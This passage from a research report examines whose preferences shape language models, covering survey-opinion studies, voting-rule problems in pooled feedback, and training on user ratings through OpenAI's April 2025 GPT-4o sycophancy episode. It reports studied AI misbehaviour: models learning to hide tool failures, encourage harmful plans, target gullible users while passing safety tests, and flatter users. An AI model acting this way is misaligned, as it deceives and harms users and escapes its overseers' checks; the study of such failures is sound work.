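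The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble InstructGPT's young, educated labellers. Santurkar and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the labellers caused the match, because OpenAI hasn't published who labelled the data for its commercial models. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained by imitation, already matched liberals better than conservatives. AI21's feedback-tuned model, however, matched much the same groups as models without such tuning.

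Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using 2,556 questions from international surveys. Their model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but even there the match could be poor. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

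Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's opinions, but sometimes produced a stereotype. When told to answer as a Russian, it gave a 74% probability to calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. Only about 31% of Russians chose that option, the same share as Americans. Asking the questions in Russian still produced answers closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

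Most of this model's human feedback came from North Americans who roughly matched the US census. But Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. The mostly English text used in the model's original training may have mattered more.

Ryan, Held and Yang's *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared small open models before and after tuning to isolate the effect of tuning. In Meta's Llama 2, tuning widened the gap between agreement with Americans and agreement with Jordanians from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The model's agreement with Nigerians was 2.5 points higher than with Americans before tuning and 3.5 points lower afterwards. The other tuned models shifted in the same direction, but for three of the four, the preference judgments came from GPT-4 rather than people, so choosing different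 labellers wouldn't have changed them.

Ryan and colleagues also found unequal gains on a task with correct answers. Models had to work out the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before tuning, accuracy was low and differed by about one percentage point between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy by 29 points on American English, 20 on Nigerian and 15 on Indian. The largest gap between dialects in any tuned model was 17 points.

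More reassuringly, the same study found that tuning improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers had aimed mainly at English. In one case, about 13% of the fine-tuning data was in other languages. The study also found that a reward model called Starling ranked countries much as Americans had in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93, but the language model trained against it hardly shared that ranking. This suggests that a reward model's bias has little effect on topics that the training prompts don't cover.

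### What newer models show

Recent models still resemble some populations more than others. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared World Values Survey results with 840 answers that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave to ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries. All three models gave more individualist advice than the survey results suggested, especially for Nigeria. But their advice for Japan was less individualist, which the paper attributes to old stereotypes. The bias was almost the same size in Claude and GPT-5.4 and smaller in Gemini.

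*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises tests in which naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT models closer to local values for 71–81% of countries, although the models still defaulted to Western values.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six frontier models still leaned left on US-style political questionnaires in April 2026, but that their answers also shifted with cues about who was asking. Part of the measured lean was therefore sycophancy towards the kind of person who would presumably ask such questions, and a conservative user might get different answers.

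Results vary more in open-ended writing. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examines what six models wrote about 107 issues from the Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 issues, while Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50 and DeepSeek's on 38. The propositions varied in political direction, so these figures measure how readily a model takes a side, not whether it leans left or right.

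Models can often predict how groups differ, even when their default answers don't reflect those differences. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted the direction of differences between groups in European surveys about 79% to 83% of the time. Models have done worse when asked to play individual citizens. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers had GPT-6-sol answer as 640 invented people, and the results differed from real opinion by about 31 percentage points on average. None of the six models tested got the direction of most group differences right.

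All these figures depend on the test. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) cites research in which results varied with question format and a good match on one cultural dimension didn't predict a good match on others. The evidence for a Western tilt is strong because the tilt appears across methods, but the size of any one gap is less certain.

### What happens when a provider pools everyone's choices

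A provider could avoid unrepresentative labellers by asking a perfect sample of the public, but it would still have to combine their answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The pairwise formula fits those choices when:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

This gap correctly records the split, but reinforcement learning can exaggerate it. The best solution to the penalised problem multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up giving A 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, B would appear about once in 640 million answers. Real training stops short of this solution, but strong optimisation still makes the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest.

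Preserving the 60–40 split wouldn't necessarily serve people better. If the model gives everyone A, 60% get the answer they prefer. If it picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time without knowing who is asking, an average of 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To do better than 60%, the model needs information about the user or an answer that both groups like.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on information missing from its data, such as who they are. They proved that the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. When there are more than two answers, the one a majority likes best can lose under this rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward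 model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose the provider adds a third answer, C, which is a slightly worse copy of B. Everyone prefers B to C, and the same 60% of people prefer A to both. A's average win rate is therefore 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, so its average is 70%. The reward model now ranks B first, although 60% of people still prefer A. This matters for language models because they often produce several similar answers to the same prompt.

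No voting rule avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, unless one person decides everything. Reasonable rules can also disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
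| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C wins although it has the fewest first choices. Instant runoff eliminates C first, then elects A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A third rule, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest majority, A's 12 to 11 over B, and elects B. A developer who trains an ordinary reward model on everyone's comparisons has in effect chosen the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

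Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant benefits the 20% who need it by 10 points each and inconveniences the other 80% by one point each, the average benefit is 1.2 points, but 80% of customers still choose the answer that leaves it out.

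The researchers proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Pooling is harmless when hidden differences act like the same random noise on every answer. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky because the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

Averaging ratings would also encourage exaggeration. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person honestly rates an answer 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6, for an average of 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4. The median stays at 6 either way, so a provider that used medians would remove this incentive.

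Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining people's preferences openly. A panel could rank the answers to each prompt, and the developer could combine those rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. Or the developer could combine a model's predictions of how each member of a representative population would rate an answer. Neither proposal comes with experiments, and the second depends on accurate predictions of people who never gave feedback. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that researchers have since worked out conditions under which particular training methods violate standard fairness requirements.

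### Asking a wider range of people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The group included samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Participants were paid, as labellers are, but like users they wrote their own prompts, many of them about values or controversies, and rated the answers from up to four of 21 models.

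The ranking of models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In the US data, choices by 100 white participants gave the whole population slightly better results on average than choices by a representative sample of 100, but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a given participant's favourite of the four on screen.

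Raters with diverse preferences can't express them if the answers are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a Meta project that surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, including one that reflected traditional or security-minded values and one that reflected secular or individualist values.

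People's choices varied widely within each country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all the answers were secular and individualist, which matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from the same model didn't include one that reflected traditional values, or one that reflected security-minded values. For example, a religious labeller who wanted comfort from their faith after a death might have to choose among four secular replies.

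Zhang and colleagues' simple remedy was to ask one model for four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on these answers learned whichever values the researchers targeted and beat the original model about 70–90% of the time, while those fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers did little better than chance. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make preferences easier to learn, but it doesn't show that real people were happier with the models.

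The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

OpenAI tried to use public opinion to revise its Model Spec, a published document that describes how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt in a set on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

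Participants could influence the rules, but OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest after internal review. The company had also chosen the prompts, required participants to read English and didn't show them the final proposals. OpenAI had already trained its ranking model on human preference data, which may have raised the agreement figure.

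### Users aren't a representative sample either

A provider that trained on user signals instead of labellers' feedback would leave out people who never use chatbots. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, only about one in nine people worldwide. The signals also come largely from people using consumer products, since business conversations are mostly excluded from training by default.

Feedback from users gives more weight to people who use the model often. When PRISM's participants described their habits in late 2023, 7% used language models every day, 21% every week and 20% every month. Daily users made up about one in seven of these three groups combined, but they would produce about two-thirds of the conversations if daily users had one a day, weekly users one a week and monthly users one a month. A provider can limit this by capping each person's contribution, as OpenAI did with customers'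 prompts for InstructGPT.

The user population also changes quickly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. The participants do paid online studies, so the figures don't describe the general public, but they suggest that ratings from 2023 and 2025 came from quite different groups of users.

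If a group rarely uses a product, the provider gets little evidence of which answers the group likes and also sees few of its questions, which can differ from those of other groups. In PRISM, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did.

Models that do well with volunteers may do worse with a recruited sample. GPT models ranked significantly lower among PRISM's recruited participants than among Chatbot Arena's volunteers, while some open models ranked higher. The two groups also asked about different subjects and had different reasons for taking part, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who was voting.

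There is much less evidence about who presses the rating buttons in commercial products. None of these studies links such ratings to the age, income or country of the people who gave them. PRISM and Community Alignment asked every participant for judgments, so they can't show who would have given one without being asked. Missing feedback also hides strong needs. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students are outvoted even if every customer responds, and they would have even less influence if they responded less often.

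### When the choice of people matters less

For many tasks, such as giving the correct refund deadline, it may not matter much who gives the feedback. In the PRISM survey, most respondents agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Respondents were more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with scores spread widely around an average of 54. Labellers who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data still preferred its answers to GPT-3's.

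But the dialect results show that a model can serve groups unequally even when everyone agrees on the right answer. People also disagree about more than politics. *Diverging Preferences* found frequent conflicts over length, detail and layout. In the Meta survey, people's preferences differed even for everyday requests such as travel advice, though the researchers had written the answers to differ in values. Developers don't need to poll the world about arithmetic, because people broadly agree on it, but such agreement doesn't justify using one narrow group to set a model's style or test how well it understands people.

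Another argument is that labellers apply the provider's rules rather than their own tastes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation. Published rules let outsiders see and criticise choices that would otherwise stay hidden in thousands of labels, and they can protect a minority that would always be outvoted.

Someone still has to write and interpret the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its document leaves room for interpretation. For example, two careful readers could rank answers differently under the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Including an aim in the rules may not achieve it, either. Durmus and colleagues tested an Anthropic model whose principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, yet its answers resembled American opinion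 more than that of most other countries.

Personalisation looks more promising for minorities, because a model that knows which users prefer B can give it to them without taking A away from anyone else. PRISM-X tested this with four versions of an assistant built on Llama models. One had learned from all PRISM participants' ratings together, and another had also learned a separate profile for each person. A third read a description of the user in its prompt, and the fourth had no extra tuning. The 530 returning participants talked to all four without knowing which was which:

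| Version | First choice after one answer | Average rating compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with individual profiles | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| No extra tuning | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Individual profiles raised ratings only about 1.5 points out of 100 above what pooled tuning had achieved. Answer length explained much of the apparent harm from descriptions in the prompt, which made answers shorter, and much of the benefit of pooled tuning, which made them longer. But the version with individual profiles kept a significant advantage over the untuned model after the researchers adjusted for length.

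Both tuned versions were also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded those traits. A model that learns one person's preferences may learn to flatter that person better. Kirk and colleagues used a small model and ratings from only a few conversations per person, so more data might increase the benefit of personalisation, the flattery or both. The averages don't show whether people with unusual preferences gained more than others.

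Participants found personalisation much more acceptable when it used preferences they had stated or ratings they had given (an average of 74 out of 100) than when it inferred preferences from their behaviour or background (53). A provider that asks for preferences openly will learn less about people who don't answer. Both kinds of personalisation leave out people who aren't users, such as the residents of the quiet district, who have no profile in the travel company's assistant.

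## User ratings become a reward, and GPT-4o turns sycophantic (2020–2025)

The main argument for training on users' own ratings is that users know what they wanted, while labellers have to guess. For example, a shop owner who wanted a catalogue entry but got an advertisement can press thumbs-down.

User ratings are also cheap. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) argues that paying contractors to rank tens of thousands of answers is slow and expensive, and that contractors find it hard to judge how engaging an answer is. Williams and colleagues warn against training on user feedback, but acknowledge that free data could let a provider train continuously, that satisfied users tend to use a product more, and that a model trained on users' reactions could adapt to each person's needs.

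Large services can collect huge numbers of ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100 of them rated a single answer, OpenAI would get 5 million ratings in a week. By comparison, InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts in the whole project.

### Two early trials with live users

For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues at MIT and Google put a range of small dialogue models online and let people chat with them. They collected 46,061 exchanges, each with a person's message and a bot's reply. People could use buttons to vote a reply up or down. The researchers trained new bots on the saved exchanges, not during live chats, because they feared that people would teach a live bot abusive language.

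People voted too rarely for the votes to be of much use, even though the researchers had asked them to vote. A bot trained on the votes won no more upvotes than the others. Jaques and colleagues recommended learning instead from the text of people's replies, such as laughter or cheerful words, which provides far more data. Their evidence for this is thin, because in the final test paid workers rated the bot trained on votes 2.53 out of 7 for quality and the bot trained on users' mood 2.60, a difference well within the margin of error. A model trained without any feedback had the highest total score.

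Chai Research, where Irvine works, had far more data. Its app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and had millions of daily users by 2023. It asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. They gave four stars 84% of the time and one star 1.6% of the time, so the ratings did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones.

Chai trained reward models on several kinds of user signal but didn't retrain the chatbot. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the reward model picked one. In A/B tests, reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by about 10% at most. A model that predicted whether the user would keep talking lengthened them by about 50%, and the largest gain in any test was 70%. Another model, which predicted whether the user would both keep talking and not ask for a replacement reply, raised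 the share of new users still active after 30 days by 30%.

Irvine and colleagues treated long conversations and return visits as the goal, so their results don't show whether the chosen replies were true or good for the people who read them. Long conversations also aren't a simple measure of approval, since Jaques and colleagues had found that upvoted replies did not come with longer conversations.

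### Repeated training on thumbs

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues tested what could happen if a provider repeatedly trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the current model talked to users simulated by other language models, which also estimated how satisfied each user would be. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with KTO, the method for single ratings. They used the new model in the next round, so the data was always on-policy.

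They built four settings with about 128,000 different opening situations, and chose them because they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour there:

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Expresses a strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or turn violent | To encourage the wish and even give practical tips |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure |
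| Advice | Asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To play down the risks and nudge the user towards trying it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the booking setting, ratings can reward a lie that no user wants. The traveller can't see the booking tool's error message, and tends to give a thumbs-down if the model reports it. If the model claims to have booked the ticket, the traveller is pleased and rates the answer before discovering the truth. The model learned to tell this lie. It also learned to carry on asking for details as if the tool had never failed, or to try to talk the traveller out of the trip.

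In the advice setting, the rating depended partly on what the user did next. Simulated users who went ahead with the harmful activity enjoyed it in the short term and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it shows that a model can learn to influence people's actions if those actions affect later ratings.

The original model almost never behaved harmfully, apart from some answers in the advice setting and a tendency to agree about politics. The new behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way. A different training method gave similar results in early tests, so KTO is probably not the cause.

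### Targeting a small minority

In those first experiments, bad behaviour could get high ratings from every simulated user. This is especially implausible for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rated harmful encouragement highly.

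Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sound advice. These details often implied that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but without such hints the model could still learn to target gameable users from other cues that distinguished them.

A simple calculation shows why the other 98% of users offer so little protection. Suppose everyone gives a thumbs-up to the kind of answer they like and a thumbs-down to the other kind:

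| Model's behaviour | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 98% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 2% |
| Encouragement for the 2%, sound advice for the rest | 100% |

The model learns from the majority's thumbs-down ratings not to encourage those users. They never see what it tells the others, so they can't object to it. A provider that watched only the overall approval rate would see it rise by two points and might conclude that the model had improved.

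A model can't easily target paid labellers in this way, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only the tricks that work on labellers in general. But users' messages contain many clues about them, and a feature that remembers past conversations provides more.

### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, so a provider could have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

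They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harmfulness. In a fourth version, they used the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have booked a ticket. But the model then learned to discourage travellers from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to flag this, and a real traveller would presumably be less likely to object. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

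Standard tests didn't reliably detect the damage. Scores for sycophancy and toxic language often hardly changed, even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the therapy model's scores were the same as before training, probably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its bad behaviour. The researchers recommend checking the model's answers in conversations like those it was trained on, which outsiders usually don't have.

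Reading the model's reasoning was not a simple solution either. When the researchers had a trained model write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### What simulated users can't show

The ratings in these experiments came from language models playing the users, not from real people. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful answers, so the results show what a model can learn from such ratings but not how often real people give them. The model being trained may also have exploited quirks of the simulated users. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable.

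Williams and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't need most people to be gameable. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had been gameable, that would have been 10 million people. They add that an experiment with real users would have been expensive and perhaps unethical, since it would have exposed people to harmful advice. They also cite work by Wen's team, which used human evaluators. Critics later found flaws in that team's setup, so the work supports their argument less strongly than it seemed to in 2024.

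Another difference from commercial training, which may matter more, is that ratings were the only reward in the basic experiments, so no other reward discouraged the harmful behaviour. A provider would normally combine ratings with other rewards, and the outcome would depend on how much weight each one had.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The balance went wrong in practice with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained updates to the model. After fine-tuning it on good answers, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, based on whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users liked them.

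OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected a fairly subtle update and didn't announce it in advance. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025), a blogger, cited a Reddit post by someone whose business idea was literally excrement on a stick. ChatGPT had called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

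By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, as the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which it could do because it hosted the model. The restoration took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

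OpenAI first attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer, more cautious account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

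OpenAI called this an "early assessment". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from ratings. Using ratings also wasn't entirely new, since OpenAI's first post described thumbs-up and thumbs-down as part of how it normally taught its models.

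OpenAI has not published the weights of its rewards, but an example with invented numbers shows how such changes can combine. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on predicted user ratings. A flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and ratings have a weight of w, the totals are:

candid answer = 1.0 + 0.2w

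flattering answer = 0.8 + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.2, which happens once w exceeds about 0.29. Ratings therefore don't need to be the main reward to decide the outcome. Weakening the primary reward lowers the threshold:

| Weight of primary reward | Weight of ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.050 | 1.025 |
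| 0.8 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.070 | 1.115 |

Adding ratings with a weight of 0.25 leaves the candid answer ahead, and so does cutting the primary reward to 0.8. Making both changes puts the flattering answer ahead, so a team that tested each one separately would miss the problem.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the model is equally likely to give either answer at first, and the drift penalty has the weight used for InstructGPT, 0.02. With the primary reward at full strength and a ratings weight of 0.25, the model that maximises the training objective gives the flattering answer 22% of the time. Raising the ratings weight to 0.35 increases that to 90%, which users would notice as a different personality.

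### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had run several kinds of test before the release, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Experienced staff had also tried the model by hand, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because a small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

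The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same signal as the new reward. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the new reward was also based on thumbs ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in a test based on user ratings. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias. Detecting the problem required different evidence, such as a test of whether the model corrects users who are wrong.

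Semafor cites a harsher view from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who saw the episode as a sign that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". OpenAI has confirmed that it rewarded the model for approval and looked at usage when testing it. Its account doesn't show that it trained the model to keep people talking, which was Chai's goal when it selected replies.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to improve its A/B tests and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It didn't promise to stop using ratings as a reward, though in its first post it had promised to give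 much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Paid labellers showed a modest bias towards agreement in earlier studies. Since the GPT-4o episode, several experiments have tested how people react when a chatbot flatters them personally. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict. In the other, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives.

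In both experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. They were also more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other one, which suggests many didn't recognise the flattery. A later version of the study, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

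However, the live experiment compared the sycophantic chatbot with an unusually harsh one, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Users may therefore have preferred the sycophantic chatbot partly because they disliked being condemned.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, presenting several perspectives without taking sides. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more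 likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

This is a clear majority, but nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would still tend to favour flattery, because pooling turns any 55–45 split into a general preference.

### How much flattery is enough

People may prefer an ordinary, fairly agreeable chatbot to a blunt one but not want it to be even more agreeable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. About 200 people discussed political questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others got feedback on emails they had written.

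The researchers also tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user pressed it to accept a different answer. The accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Yet people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions earned no significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed small differences. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly either.

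Making a chatbot more flattering can even put people off. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investments, public policy and sharing money. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, users found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less interested in using it again, though this result was weaker.

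Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. They compared their ordinary chatbot with 102 other models and found it about as sycophantic as the average, with no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. Although the chatbot was moderately sycophantic, its advice still drew people with opposite inclinations closer together, because it also gave them useful information.

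These two studies are consistent if approval rises as a model becomes more agreeable, then levels off or falls. Training on ratings would then make a model more flattering only up to a point, but at that point it could still give way to mistaken users much too often. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so their study can't show whether users would object to more candour. Their tasks were also less personal than the conflicts in the other experiments, in which people may have more reason to want support.

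### Ratings from real conversations

These experiments used paid participants, whereas Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users had voluntarily given Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Examples included confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy and scripting a user's message to a romantic partner word for word.

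Across subjects, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but much lower when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often because they had come to regret it. Someone who sends a message drafted by Claude may learn the same day that it was a mistake, but a user who accepts a false belief may never find out, and so would have no reason to give a thumbs-down.

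This is the closest real-world evidence to the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but it doesn't test the same claim. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who choose to give ratings aren't typical. The data also doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic trained on these ratings.

A separate test is somewhat reassuring on that last point. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of them 32 times. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best answer to each prompt. Selecting with this broader reward didn't change the rate of harmful answers much in either direction.

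### What OpenAI has said since

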